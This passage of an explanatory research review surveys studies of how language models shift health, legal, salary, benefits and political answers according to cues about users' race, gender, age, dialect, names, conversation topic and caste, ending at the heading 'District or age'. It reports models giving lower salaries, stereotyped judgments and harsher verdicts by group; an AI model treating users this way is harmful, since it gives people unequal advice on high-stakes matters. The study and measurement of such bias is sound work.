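Models may infer little about real users from a conversation, but even a weak guess could do harm if it changed high-stakes advice about health, law, pay, benefits or money. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested for this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, using real people's conversations with chatbots. They put each conversation before an unrelated question, such as whether to see a doctor about a headache, and checked whether the answer depended on who had written the conversation.

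### The conversations and the questions

The conversations come from PRISM, a dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited people online in late 2023 and paid them to talk to language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four of 21 models and carried on with the one they liked best. The dataset contains 8,011 short conversations by 1,396 people, who also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country of birth.

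These users are real, unlike Alexei or the simulated man who liked clothing design. But they were paid to talk, often about controversial subjects, so their conversations may not resemble everyday use. About 65 per cent of the people surveyed were white, 59 per cent had a degree, and only 21 of the 1,500 were non-binary.

Kearney and colleagues wrote 534 questions on five subjects. Each has a yes-or-no or single-number answer, and the right answer shouldn't depend on the user's sociodemographic group. A doctor checked this for the questions about medical symptoms.

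| Subject | Questions | Example | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 102 | Should I see a doctor about a headache that has lasted two days? | How often the model recommends medical help |
| Law | 100 | Can my landlord in Seattle raise my rent without notice? | How often the answer favours the user |
| Benefits | 100 | Can a veteran's relative get a certain life insurance? | How often the model says the user is eligible |
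| Politics | 132 | Do bans on assault weapons reduce mass shootings? | How often the answer fits a liberal view |
| Pay | 100 | What salary should I ask for in this software job? | The suggested salary |

The researchers combined every conversation with every question, producing about 4.3 million prompts for each of two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For yes-or-no questions, they recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer.

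For health and law, they also chose the versions of the questions that each model was least certain about. For example, if a model was certain about its answer for a one-day headache but uncertain for a two-day headache, they used the two-day version. This makes small influences easier to detect, but those influences would probably matter less for questions with a clear answer.

The final question stays the same, but the conversations before it differ in topic, length, the chatbot's replies and the user's way of writing, so this isn't quite a counterfactual test. The researchers adjusted for the type of conversation, the chatbot involved and usually the user's other attributes, but not for the topic. Some users may also have stated their identity outright.

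### Group differences in every subject

Kearney and colleagues first counted the questions on which a model gave two groups significantly different answers (p < 0.05). If identity made no difference, about 5 per cent of questions would show such a difference by chance. In some subjects, more than half showed one between Black and white users, or between women and men. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on nearly half the health questions.

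These differences could cancel out if some favoured one group and some the other, so the researchers tested whether the answers within a subject moved in a consistent direction, and found that the answers often did. Both models tended to recommend medical help more often to non-white users than to white users, except for users of mixed ethnicity. They recommended it less often to older users. They were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they qualified for benefits.

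On political questions, women, non-binary users and Hispanic users got more liberal answers, while Black users and older users got more conservative ones. The models suggested lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, and lower salaries to older users than to younger ones. However, Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. Legal advice was the least consistent, with one model tending to disfavour the groups that the other favoured.

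The researchers checked whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were right, so it is hard to tell whom most of these differences hurt. If a model advises more Black users to see a doctor, they may get better care or more unnecessary appointments. Half the benefits questions describe someone who doesn't qualify, so a "no" might make a woman miss out on a benefit or save her a pointless application. The age gap in medical advice is more worrying, since many illnesses are more dangerous for older people.

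The gaps were also small. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers express the gaps in log odds, and their charts for gender and ethnicity extend only to about 0.1. A shift of 0.1 would raise a probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent. With thousands of conversations, a gap of that size can easily be statistically significant.

The test for a consistent direction may also make the results look more certain than they are. Each conversation contributes about a hundred answers per subject, and if a conversation pushes those answers all the same way, they aren't independent evidence. The researchers say their statistical model allows for differences between questions, but they don't say whether it allows for differences between conversations.

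### How large the gaps are

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (June 2026), Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment to measure the size of the gaps. They drew 50 questions from each subject and used three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They recorded the answer each model gave and averaged it over the 50 questions, so each conversation counted once per subject.

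Besides PRISM, they used 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants lived in India and the United States. In about three-quarters of these, participants started from a message the dataset's creators had written, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry.

Group differences were significant in 136 of 240 comparisons, even at a stricter threshold of 0.01. Chance alone would produce two or three. So the differences exist, but they are small. In the significant comparisons on pay, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest suggested salaries averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The average gap is about 0.4 per cent of an $80,000 salary.

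For the other subjects, the average gap between the two most distinct groups ranged from 0.66 percentage points for law to 2.22 for benefits. The largest gap was 4.86 points, also for benefits, or about two questions in 50. But two individual conversations could lead to suggested salaries $20,000 apart, or yes-or-no results 50 points apart. Groups also differed much less from each other than from the no-cue baseline, in which the model saw no conversation.

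The two studies measure slightly different things. If only the final answer is recorded, a shift from 60 to 55 per cent "yes" goes undetected, while a shift from 51 to 49 per cent appears as a complete reversal. Still, the salary gaps are similar in size, and the studies differ mainly in how they describe them. Kearney and colleagues warn that such biases could widen wage gaps and give people different political facts. Their significance tests show that group differences are widespread, but not that a typical member of any group would notice one.

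Stating an identity can have a much larger effect. When users stated their gender in Born and colleagues' experiment, the average salary gap was about seven times the $342 found here, though that experiment used different models and questions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also used PRISM conversations as an identity cue and found that they affected advice differently from an outright statement of identity.

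### Whether models can tell who is asking

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tested whether models could work out a user's attributes from a PRISM conversation. They asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than the three that gave advice, to choose one option for each of seven attributes. It answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations and refused mainly when the topic was controversial.

The table compares its guesses with the simple strategy of always guessing the largest group. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which for a single choice like this equals the percentage of correct guesses.

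| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than this strategy only for gender and English proficiency. It often predicted that users were young, male, white and native speakers, and it never predicted that a user was 55 or older.

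The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations of Llama and Gemma, this time using real conversations instead of template introductions. In some later layers, the probes did better than guessing the largest group for nearly every attribute. But in tests with two equally common groups, their best scores were around 70, compared with about 50 for chance.

This makes it unlikely that the models were confidently identifying users and then tailoring their advice. It doesn't rule out a weaker influence, since the activations did contain some information about users' groups, and a faint signal might be enough to produce a small gap in advice. Kimi also wasn't one of the models whose advice the researchers had measured.

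### What people had been talking about

To find what did predict the advice, Neplenbroek and colleagues described each conversation with a long list of features. These included the user's demographics, the topic, emotions, politeness, readability and length. They then fitted an elastic net, a type of regression that can handle many overlapping features. It chooses a coefficient $\beta_j$ for each feature so as to minimise

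$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's average answer after conversation $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the regression's prediction of it. The other two terms, weighted by the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, penalise large coefficients, so a feature gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalties.

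The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. For Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment conversations, the largest coefficient for a topic was about 50 times the largest for a demographic attribute, and the regression accounted for 78 per cent of the variation. Llama suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after those about tight budgets or looking for a job. The dataset's creators had supplied most of the opening messages, so this pattern is unlikely to arise just because different kinds of people choose to talk about luxury travel.

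Some of the other effects make little sense as personalisation. The models were more likely to recommend medical attention after a conversation about pets or adventurous holidays than after a request for creative writing. A conversation about the plot of *1984* or *The Handmaid's Tale* made their answers to factual political questions more liberal. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma's legal answers became more favourable to the user, while Qwen's became less favourable.

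The evidence that topic influences answers is weaker on PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues had sorted the opening messages into only 22 topics and left about 30 per cent unsorted. For salary advice, the largest topic coefficient was still 12 times as large as the largest demographic coefficient for Llama, but only slightly larger for Qwen. Topic had almost no influence on Qwen's political answers.

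The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users. When two users belonged to the same group and discussed the same topic, the salaries Gemma suggested for them differed by $1,483 on average. The average difference was $1,508 when only their group differed, $1,677 when only their topic differed, and $1,681 when both differed. Topic therefore mattered more than group, but most of the difference remained even when users shared both, so something else in the conversations must account for much of the variation in Gemma's advice.

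### When looking for a job stands in for age

A topic can create a gap between groups if one group raises it more often. PRISM's job search topic covers 448 conversations, with opening messages such as "I can't find a job and I don't know what to do." Kirk and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over were less likely to start a conversation on this topic than people aged 18 to 24. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, the models suggested lower salaries after job search conversations. This helps explain why younger users got slightly lower suggestions on average, although the models could hardly infer users' ages.

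The part of a gap that comes from topics can be written as

$$\text{gap}=\sum_t (p_{t,\text{young}}-p_{t,\text{old}})\,e_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a group's conversations that are about topic $t$, and $e_t$ is the effect of that topic on the suggested salary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talking about a job search lowers the suggestion by $1,000, and that 10 per cent of young users' conversations are about this, compared with 4 per cent of older users'. The difference of 6 percentage points, multiplied by $1,000, lowers the young group's average by $60 relative to the older group's.

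But the $60 is an average. In this example, nine in ten young users lose nothing, while the tenth loses $1,000, as does any older user who is looking for work. Someone who has struggled to find a job and finally has an offer may also be especially likely to act on the advice. The effect therefore matters even when the average gap is small, and a company that checked only group averages could easily miss it.

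The lower figure is hard to justify, because the question already gives the job, the place and the user's qualifications and experience, and the user hasn't asked for a cautious figure. One could argue that a person who badly needs a job should ask for less to avoid losing the offer. Suggesting more money to someone who has been chatting about luxury travel is even harder to justify.

Topic doesn't account for all the differences between groups. When the researchers added topic to the regressions, the influence of demographic attributes fell by about 15 per cent on average. The fall was about 9 per cent on PRISM, where people chose their own topics, and 21 per cent on the Community Alignment conversations, where most people were given an opening message. If the influence fell because different groups raise different topics, the fall should be larger on PRISM. Some of the fall may therefore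 be a side effect of adding hundreds of topics to a regression that penalises large coefficients.

In Kirk and colleagues' data, identity and the type of conversation together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether a person raised a given topic. Topic is therefore a fairly weak indicator of a person's demographic group, even when it strongly affects the advice.

The two studies' findings on age also differ. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary suggestions for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users. The job-search effect can't explain Kearney and colleagues' result, because older people talked less about looking for a job, which should have raised their suggested salaries. The studies used different models, which may respond differently to the same conversations. The job-search effect fits the ethnicity results better,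 because non-white participants talked about job searches more often and Kearney and colleagues found lower suggestions for them.

### Telling the model to be fair

To test a simple remedy, Neplenbroek and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to ignore who the user is. They tested this on three subjects, using PRISM conversations and an instruction adapted from *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026). The instruction asks the model to reflect on biases that could arise from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and to make sure its advice is fair to every group.

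The table shows how many of the 22 comparisons for each subject were significant without and with the instruction, and the average gap between the two most distinct groups.

| Subject | Significant differences | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 16 → 9 | 0.72 → 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 15 → 14 | 2.16 → 2.42 points |
| Pay | 18 → 18 | $334 → $336 |

The instruction helped only with political questions, where it reduced the average gap by just 0.12 points. One likely reason is that it covers user characteristics and groups but not the topic of the conversation. If Llama suggests a lower salary because the user has been talking about a job search, it may not be using any characteristic the instruction covers. The models also had little opportunity to reflect, because the researchers had switched off written reasoning and asked for a one-word answer or a single number.

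The original tests of the fairness instruction had mixed results too. Rotar and colleagues asked three small models to recommend jobs and news stories, and changed only whether the prompt called the person "this user", used a pronoun or gave a role such as "a college student". The instruction worked best on Llama's job recommendations for people of different ages, making them 74 per cent less uneven. But it made all three models' job recommendations more uneven across genders, as measured by how many items the lists had in common. It sometimes also made models overcorrect, for example by recommending mainly news about women to a user whose pronoun was "her".

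Users can avoid the influence of an earlier conversation more directly by asking a high-stakes question in a new chat with memory switched off. The conversation about looking for a job is then no longer in the model's context. But relevant details are also lost, so someone who has already described a medical condition would have to describe it again.

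## The same identity signalled in different ways

Even in a new chat, a name, a stored profile or a dialect may indicate who is asking. Researchers often test one such cue and draw conclusions about a whole group. Those conclusions hold only if a name common among Black Americans, a question in African-American English and the words "I am Black" affect the answer in roughly the same way. Two large studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

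### Four cues for one group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They expanded Kearney and colleagues' set of questions about health, law and pay to 14,440 questions, and signalled the user's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman) in several ways.

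Two of the cues were memory entries, one giving a first name such as Tyrone and the other stating the identity, as in "User is a Black male". The third was a real past conversation by someone from the group, taken from PRISM or the Community Alignment Dataset. The fourth, used only for race, was dialect. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African-American English, so that "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". A native speaker checked all 546 phrases in the questions and corrected two.

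For each question $q$, the researchers calculated how far a cue $c$ for group $g$ moved the answer from the no-cue baseline:

$$d_{c,g}(q)=\bar{y}_{c,g}(q)-\bar{y}_0(q).$$

Here $\bar{y}_{c,g}(q)$ is the average answer with the cue and $\bar{y}_0(q)$ is the average without it. They then correlated these shifts across questions. If the cues were interchangeable, a name and a direct statement signalling the same group would shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

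The shifts had a correlation of about 0.98 across groups signalled by the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 across different cues for the same group. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signalled. Names and direct statements had a fairly high correlation of about 0.84, while dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the other cues.

Chance probably affects these correlations. For each question, the researchers averaged over a hundred Black names from each of three lists, but they had only one translation into dialect. The dialect averages are therefore noisier, which lowers their correlations. All the shifts are also measured from the same baseline, so random error in the baseline moves them together and raises the correlations. The contrast between 0.98 and 0.66 is more informative than either number alone.

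### When the gap changes direction

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average answer for Black users by the average for white users, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. For OLMo's salary advice, the ratio was 0.92 with dialect and as high as 1.006 with another cue. If the model suggested $80,000 to white users, these ratios would mean $73,600 and $80,480 for Black users. Researchers testing the same model on the same jobs could therefore report a $6,400 penalty or a $480 bonus, depending on the cue they used.

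The researchers counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95 per cent confidence intervals didn't overlap. They found at least one reversal in eight of the nine combinations of task and model for race, and in eight of nine for gender. But some reversals hardly matter, as in GPT-5.2's salary advice, where the ratios for race ranged only from 0.999 to 1.018.

They also found that a single cue would lead to a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. The researchers describe this as getting the direction wrong, but the majority isn't necessarily right. In most comparisons, three of the seven or eight cues were lists of names, which nearly always agreed with one another and so could outweigh dialect or past conversations. The count also includes cases where the single cue showed no gap but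 the majority did.

### Names, statements and conversations

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares six ways of signalling a user's identity in seven models: GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Four of the cues were a name or a stated identity, placed in either the system message or the user's message. The other two were past conversations, written by a person or by a language model playing a person. The researchers tested ten identities, each defined by gender, race or age, and collected about 10.5 million responses.

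The 1,666 questions included Kearney and colleagues' advice questions, medical claims to label true or false, and requests for writing on political issues. Others came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each cue was tested in 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes. Names in the system message produced significant differences between groups in only one comparison, human conversations in nine, and identities stated in the user's message in 20.

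The table shows some of the gaps. An asterisk marks gaps significant at the 0.01 level, and a verdict is correct if it matches the Reddit community's.

| Gap | Stated by the user | Stated in the system message | Human conversation | Name in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, white minus Black | +4.0 points* | +1.1 points* | −1.2 points* | −0.1 points |
| Suggested salary, 55 and over minus 18–34 | +$7,849* | +$5,286* | −$177 | +$58 |
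| Advised to seek medical help, 55 and over minus 18–34 | +13.1 points* | +10.5 points* | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |

The result also reverses in the first row, where the models were more accurate for white users than for Black users when users stated their race, but less accurate for white users when a conversation signalled it.

Age had the largest effect on salary, but only when it was stated. The models may assume that older people have more experience, although the question already gives the user's experience. For medical advice, Kearney and colleagues found that models were less likely to recommend medical help to older users when past conversations signalled their age. In this study, however, conversations made almost no difference between the oldest and youngest groups, and stating an older age made the models more likely to recommend help.

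Despite these gaps, the overall results for different cues had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. Tonneau and colleagues found a lower correlation of 0.66, but the two studies correlated different things. Here the researchers compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. A software engineer will get a higher suggested salary than a museum educator whatever the cue, so the correlation is high even if the cues have different effects. Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the baseline first, which removes most of that agreement.

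The results for human conversations need particular caution, because the researchers used only five conversations for each identity and didn't control their content. If one of the five was about looking for a job, its topic could produce a gap that looks like an effect of age or race. Collecting thousands of responses to the same five conversations doesn't solve this problem.

### Non-binary users

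In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, the models answered non-binary users significantly differently from men, women or both on six of the eight tasks. When users stated their gender in their own message, the models' verdicts on the Reddit disputes were correct 7.1 percentage points less often for non-binary users than for men, and 4.1 points less often than for women. The models also advised non-binary users to seek medical help about five points more often than they did men, told them they qualified for benefits 7.3 points more often, and gave them liberal answers to political questions 4.2 points more often.

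With human conversations, the gaps between non-binary users and men were smaller but still significant for the Reddit verdicts (1.7 points) and benefits (2.3 points). The result for benefits contradicts Kearney and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to tell non-binary users than men that they qualified. Both studies used conversations from PRISM, so the kind of cue can't explain the disagreement. But they used different models, and PRISM has so few non-binary participants that the choice of five conversations could greatly affect the results. None of these participants was Black or aged 55 or over.

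Names produced no significant differences for non-binary people. But the researchers had no list of non-binary people's names, so they used names that were about equally common among men and women. Because many men and women have such names and many non-binary people don't, the result can't show how a chatbot treats non-binary users whose names it knows.

### How strongly a cue suggests a group

The results differ partly because some cues hardly suggest a group to the model. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table shows the percentage of "Black" answers when the cue signalled a Black user.

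| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, by list | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Past conversation, by dataset | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Without any cue about race, Llama and OLMo nearly always classified the user as white, while GPT-5.2 usually chose "unknown". A small gap between Black and white names may therefore mean only that the model didn't connect the names with race. GPT-5.2 classified Black names from one list as Black more than a third of the time, but those from another less than a tenth of the time.

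The model's guess about the user's race also predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had signalled. For the same question, GPT-5.2 suggested $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white, whereas the signalled race made a difference of $238. The $1,239 difference may not be statistically significant, since the same estimate appears in a later check in the study without being marked as significant. The models were also required to guess in a separate question, and may not make these guesses when someone simply asks for salary advice.

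### What else a cue carries

A cue also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to identity. Adding past conversations lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, and made the text much more positive and polite. Names can suggest income and class as well as race. Dialect changes the question's grammar and usually makes it less formal.

Tonneau and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade needed to understand a text. Past conversations raised the grade by about five levels, while dialect lowered it by 0.65. For each additional grade level, OLMo suggested salaries $400 higher and Llama $110 higher, but GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $254 lower. The same difference in style could therefore make one model look biased in favour of a group and another look biased against it.

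OLMo never guessed that a user writing in African-American English was Black, yet it showed the largest gaps with dialect of any model. This suggests that it responded to the wording without inferring race, at least as far as the classification question could detect. Readability explains little of the effect on pay, because a drop of 0.65 grades at $400 per grade accounts for only about $260 of the $6,400 in the example above. The translation also used nicknames for some cities, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago, and made the whole request more casual. The study doesn't establish which of these changes lowered the salary.

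### Dialect

Dialect is the hardest cue to interpret, because changing the dialect changes the request itself. African-American English also has no obvious white counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared Black names with white names, but they compared African-American English with unmarked standard English, which people of every race write.

An earlier paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested how 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, respond to dialect. It adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. The models read tweets in African-American English or standard English, some of them matched in meaning, and predicted what the writer was like. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced positive words such as "brilliant", but it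 associated the dialect with negative ones such as "lazy".

The researchers then invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 per cent for defendants who wrote in African-American English and 62.1 per cent for those who wrote in standard English. In murder cases, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for African-American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. Neither random errors nor a general dislike of dialects adequately explained the stereotypes. Training on human feedback had made GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans more favourable than GPT-3's, but it had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

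These models were judging someone other than the user, so the results don't show how a chatbot answers a user who writes in dialect. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. GPT-3.5's replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, scored 19 per cent worse for stereotyping, 25 per cent worse for demeaning content and 15 per cent worse for condescension than its replies to standard American and British English.

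African-American English was an exception: its speakers didn't find the replies to it more stereotyped than those to the standard varieties. A model can evidently associate a dialect with negative traits without expressing those associations in a friendly reply. The standard English messages came from Reddit and the Singaporean English ones from text messages, so their content may also account for some of the differences. When the researchers told the models to match the writer's style, GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension of the messages than GPT-3.5's but contained more stereotypes. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated Singlish in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

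Naming a dialect can have a different effect from using it. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. They presented two writers to the models, either by showing the same passage in dialect and in standard German or by saying which kind of German each person wrote. The models then matched the writers with adjectives or made decisions about them, such as which one should apply for work as a farmhand and which as a psychiatrist.

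In these choices, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for treating dialect writers as less educated when it was given the passages. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, so the model made the stereotypical choice about 95 per cent of the time. The setup may exaggerate the bias, because a model that has to choose between two writers can score high with only a slight but consistent preference.

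Where the two methods differed significantly on the choice task, naming the dialect produced more bias than the passages did in 88 per cent of cases. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for African-American English, although they named the racial group rather than the dialect. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to avoid negative statements about race but pay less attention to statements about Bavarian. The kind of cue with the stronger effect may therefore vary by group.

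The effect of how an identity is signalled may also depend on the outcome measured. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) finds that stated profiles and dialect have different effects on how often two open-weight models refuse to answer.

### Whether the system message makes it worse

The studies differ on whether an identity has more influence in the user's message or in the system message. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, stating it in the user's message usually produced larger gaps. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found more bias when it was in the system message. This matters because a company that deploys a chatbot can put a profile in the system message without the user seeing it.

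Neumann and colleagues gave six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a user from one of 50 groups and asked for descriptions of all 50. For each described group $j$, they measured how much the negative sentiment $s_{i,j}$ varied with the user's group $i$:

$$B_j=\max_i s_{i,j}-\min_i s_{i,j}.$$

Averaged over the described groups, this range was larger when the system message gave the user's identity than when users stated it themselves, for every model except GPT-4o mini. The difference was greatest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335. When the system message identified the user as a socialist, Claude said that centrists preserve economic inequality, and when it identified the user as a nationalist, Claude said that centrists lack courage. When users stated these identities themselves, Claude described centrists to both in similar, neutral terms.

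But the system message also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Claude may simply have been following that instruction. The instruction may also explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro, after being told in the system message that the user was Black, began imitating African-American English when asked to rank patients for an organ transplant.

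The later study added no such instruction and used similar sentences in both positions, such as "The user is Black" and "I am Black". It also measured advice and accuracy instead of the range of sentiment, which a single extreme description can widen. GPT-4o mini, the only model in both studies, showed almost no difference between the two positions (−0.003) in Neumann and colleagues' test of stated identities.

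For these reasons, the experiment by Neumann and colleagues is weak evidence that the system message itself increases bias. The later study doesn't fully isolate the effect of position either, because moving the identity also changes who states it. The model may give more weight to the user's message because it comes later, or because people who mention their race often want it taken into account. Researchers would have to test the same sentence in both positions, with and without the extra instruction, to separate these explanations.

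### Reading a result from one cue

In OpenAI's test, names rarely led to harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers. But names were among the weakest cues in both of the 2026 comparisons, so that result is little evidence of how ChatGPT responds when users state their race or write in dialect. It would also be a mistake to treat a large effect of a stated identity as typical of a whole group. If stating an older age raises a suggested salary by $7,849, but only one older user in a hundred mentions it, the average increase across older users is about $78.

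To estimate what a group experiences, researchers therefore need to know how often its members give each cue, as well as how the cue affects the model's answers. Many Black Americans don't write in African-American English, and some people who do aren't Black. Users may also give several cues at once, for example by writing in dialect, having a name stored in ChatGPT's memory and having just discussed rent. Neither comparison tested such combinations, so their effects can't be calculated by adding up the separate results.

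Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting results for each cue separately, along with the range across cues. They also recommend checking what the model infers from a cue and what else the cue changes. A finding is more credible if it holds across different cues. The lower accuracy for non-binary users on the Reddit disputes partly meets this standard, because it appeared when the identity was in the user's message, in the system message and in human conversations. Repeating it with many more than five conversations would make the evidence much stronger.

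## Names, caste and gender outside the United States

OpenAI drew the names for its test of ChatGPT largely from American sources, and the later comparisons of names, dialect and stated identity used American groups such as Black and white. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 900 names from 30 countries to measure how often a model assumes a user's culture from the name alone.

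### How much a model assumes from a name

The researchers asked models for suggestions and included a name in the prompt. Another language model then judged whether the answer assumed that the user belonged to the culture associated with the name. Some answers mention a culture whoever is asking, so the researchers subtracted the no-cue baseline. For a culture $c$, the measure has the form

$$P(\text{answer assumes } c \mid \text{name from } c) - P(\text{answer assumes } c \mid \text{no name}).$$

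Suppose users ask a model what to cook, and it suggests a Japanese dish to 45 per cent of those with Japanese names and 10 per cent of those who give no name. The presumption is the difference between the two rates, 35 percentage points. Subtracting the second rate avoids counting the worldwide popularity of sushi as an assumption about the user.

Korean, Russian, Indian and Japanese names led to the strongest presumptions, while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names led to weak ones. One likely reason is that some names are common in many countries. Few people without Korean relatives are called Ji-woo, but a Filipino woman called Maria Santos shares her name with women in Portugal, Brazil and the United States. Irish habits may also be close to what models suggest to everybody, in which case subtracting those shared suggestions removes them.

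A low score therefore doesn't show that models treat these users as individuals. A model could assume Maria Santos is Brazilian, and a measure that covers only Filipino culture would record no presumption.

Migrants and their descendants often have the opposite problem, because a distinctive name may reveal where their family came from but not where or how they live. A Korean name might have 1,000 bearers, of whom 950 live in South Korea and 50 live abroad. If 2 per cent of those in South Korea and 80 per cent of those abroad ask a chatbot questions in English, that makes 19 people in South Korea and 40 elsewhere. About two-thirds of the people who use the name in English would then live outside South Korea, even though only 5 per cent of its bearers do. Many of the 40 may still cook Korean food, but they are less likely to want Korean advice about what to wear to a colleague's wedding.

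Some migrants also adopt a second name. *Name of Thrones* tested how models rank students' status by their names, and found that models ranked East and Southeast Asian students higher when they had a Western first name, particularly girls. The models were ranking the students rather than answering their questions, but the result suggests that one person could get different treatment depending on which of her names she enters.

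### What GPT-4o assumed Indian users owned

Names can also signal groups within a country, and many Indian surnames suggest a caste. The Indian state recognises three groups for purposes such as reserving university places and public jobs. Scheduled Castes (SC) were long treated as untouchable, Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities, and Other Backward Classes (OBC) are a large and varied set of disadvantaged communities. Everyone else belongs to the General category.

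Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, stated caste outright instead of relying on surnames. The dataset contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who all made the same request for financial advice. One set of 1,404 prompts varied gender, age, education, employment and whether the person lived in a city or a village. A second set of 7,020 added caste, and each prompt in a third set of 23,310 named one of 777 districts.

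Besides giving advice, GPT-4o estimated each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it. Mahajan added the three amounts and called the sum "total resources". GPT-4o wasn't told how much money anyone had, and no real person followed the advice, so both the starting and later figures are guesses.

The gap after the advice therefore has two parts:

$$\text{gap after}=\text{gap before}+\text{difference in projected gains}.$$

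The table separates them, using average total resources in thousands of rupees.

| Comparison | Gap before advice | Difference in projected gains | Gap after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men over women, gender-only set | 99.3 | 24.0 | 123.3 |
| Men over women, caste stated | 77.9 | 20.5 | 98.4 |
| Men over women, district stated | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| General over OBC | 57.0 | 15.6 | 72.6 |
| General over SC | 87.5 | 26.5 | 114.0 |
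| General over ST | 86.8 | 26.2 | 113.1 |

In the gender-only set, GPT-4o assumed that the average man started with 264,700 rupees and the average woman with 165,400, a gap of 60.1 per cent. After the advice, it projected 386,900 for the man and 263,600 for the woman, a gap of 46.8 per cent. The percentage gap fell because the women's total grew by 59 per cent and the men's by 46 per cent, but the gap in rupees widened. About four-fifths of the final gap existed before GPT-4o gave any advice, so the 46.8 per cent does not measure the harm done by the advice.

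These averages depend heavily on a minority of wealthy profiles. People aged 70 started with an average wealth of about 700,000 rupees, compared with about 14,000 for people aged 25. The median woman started with total resources of 25,000 rupees and the median man with 27,000, a gap of 8 per cent, which rose to 20 per cent after the advice. The gap can still be large at the median, however, as GPT-4o projected a median monthly income after the advice of 18,000 rupees for men and 10,000 for women.

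### District or age

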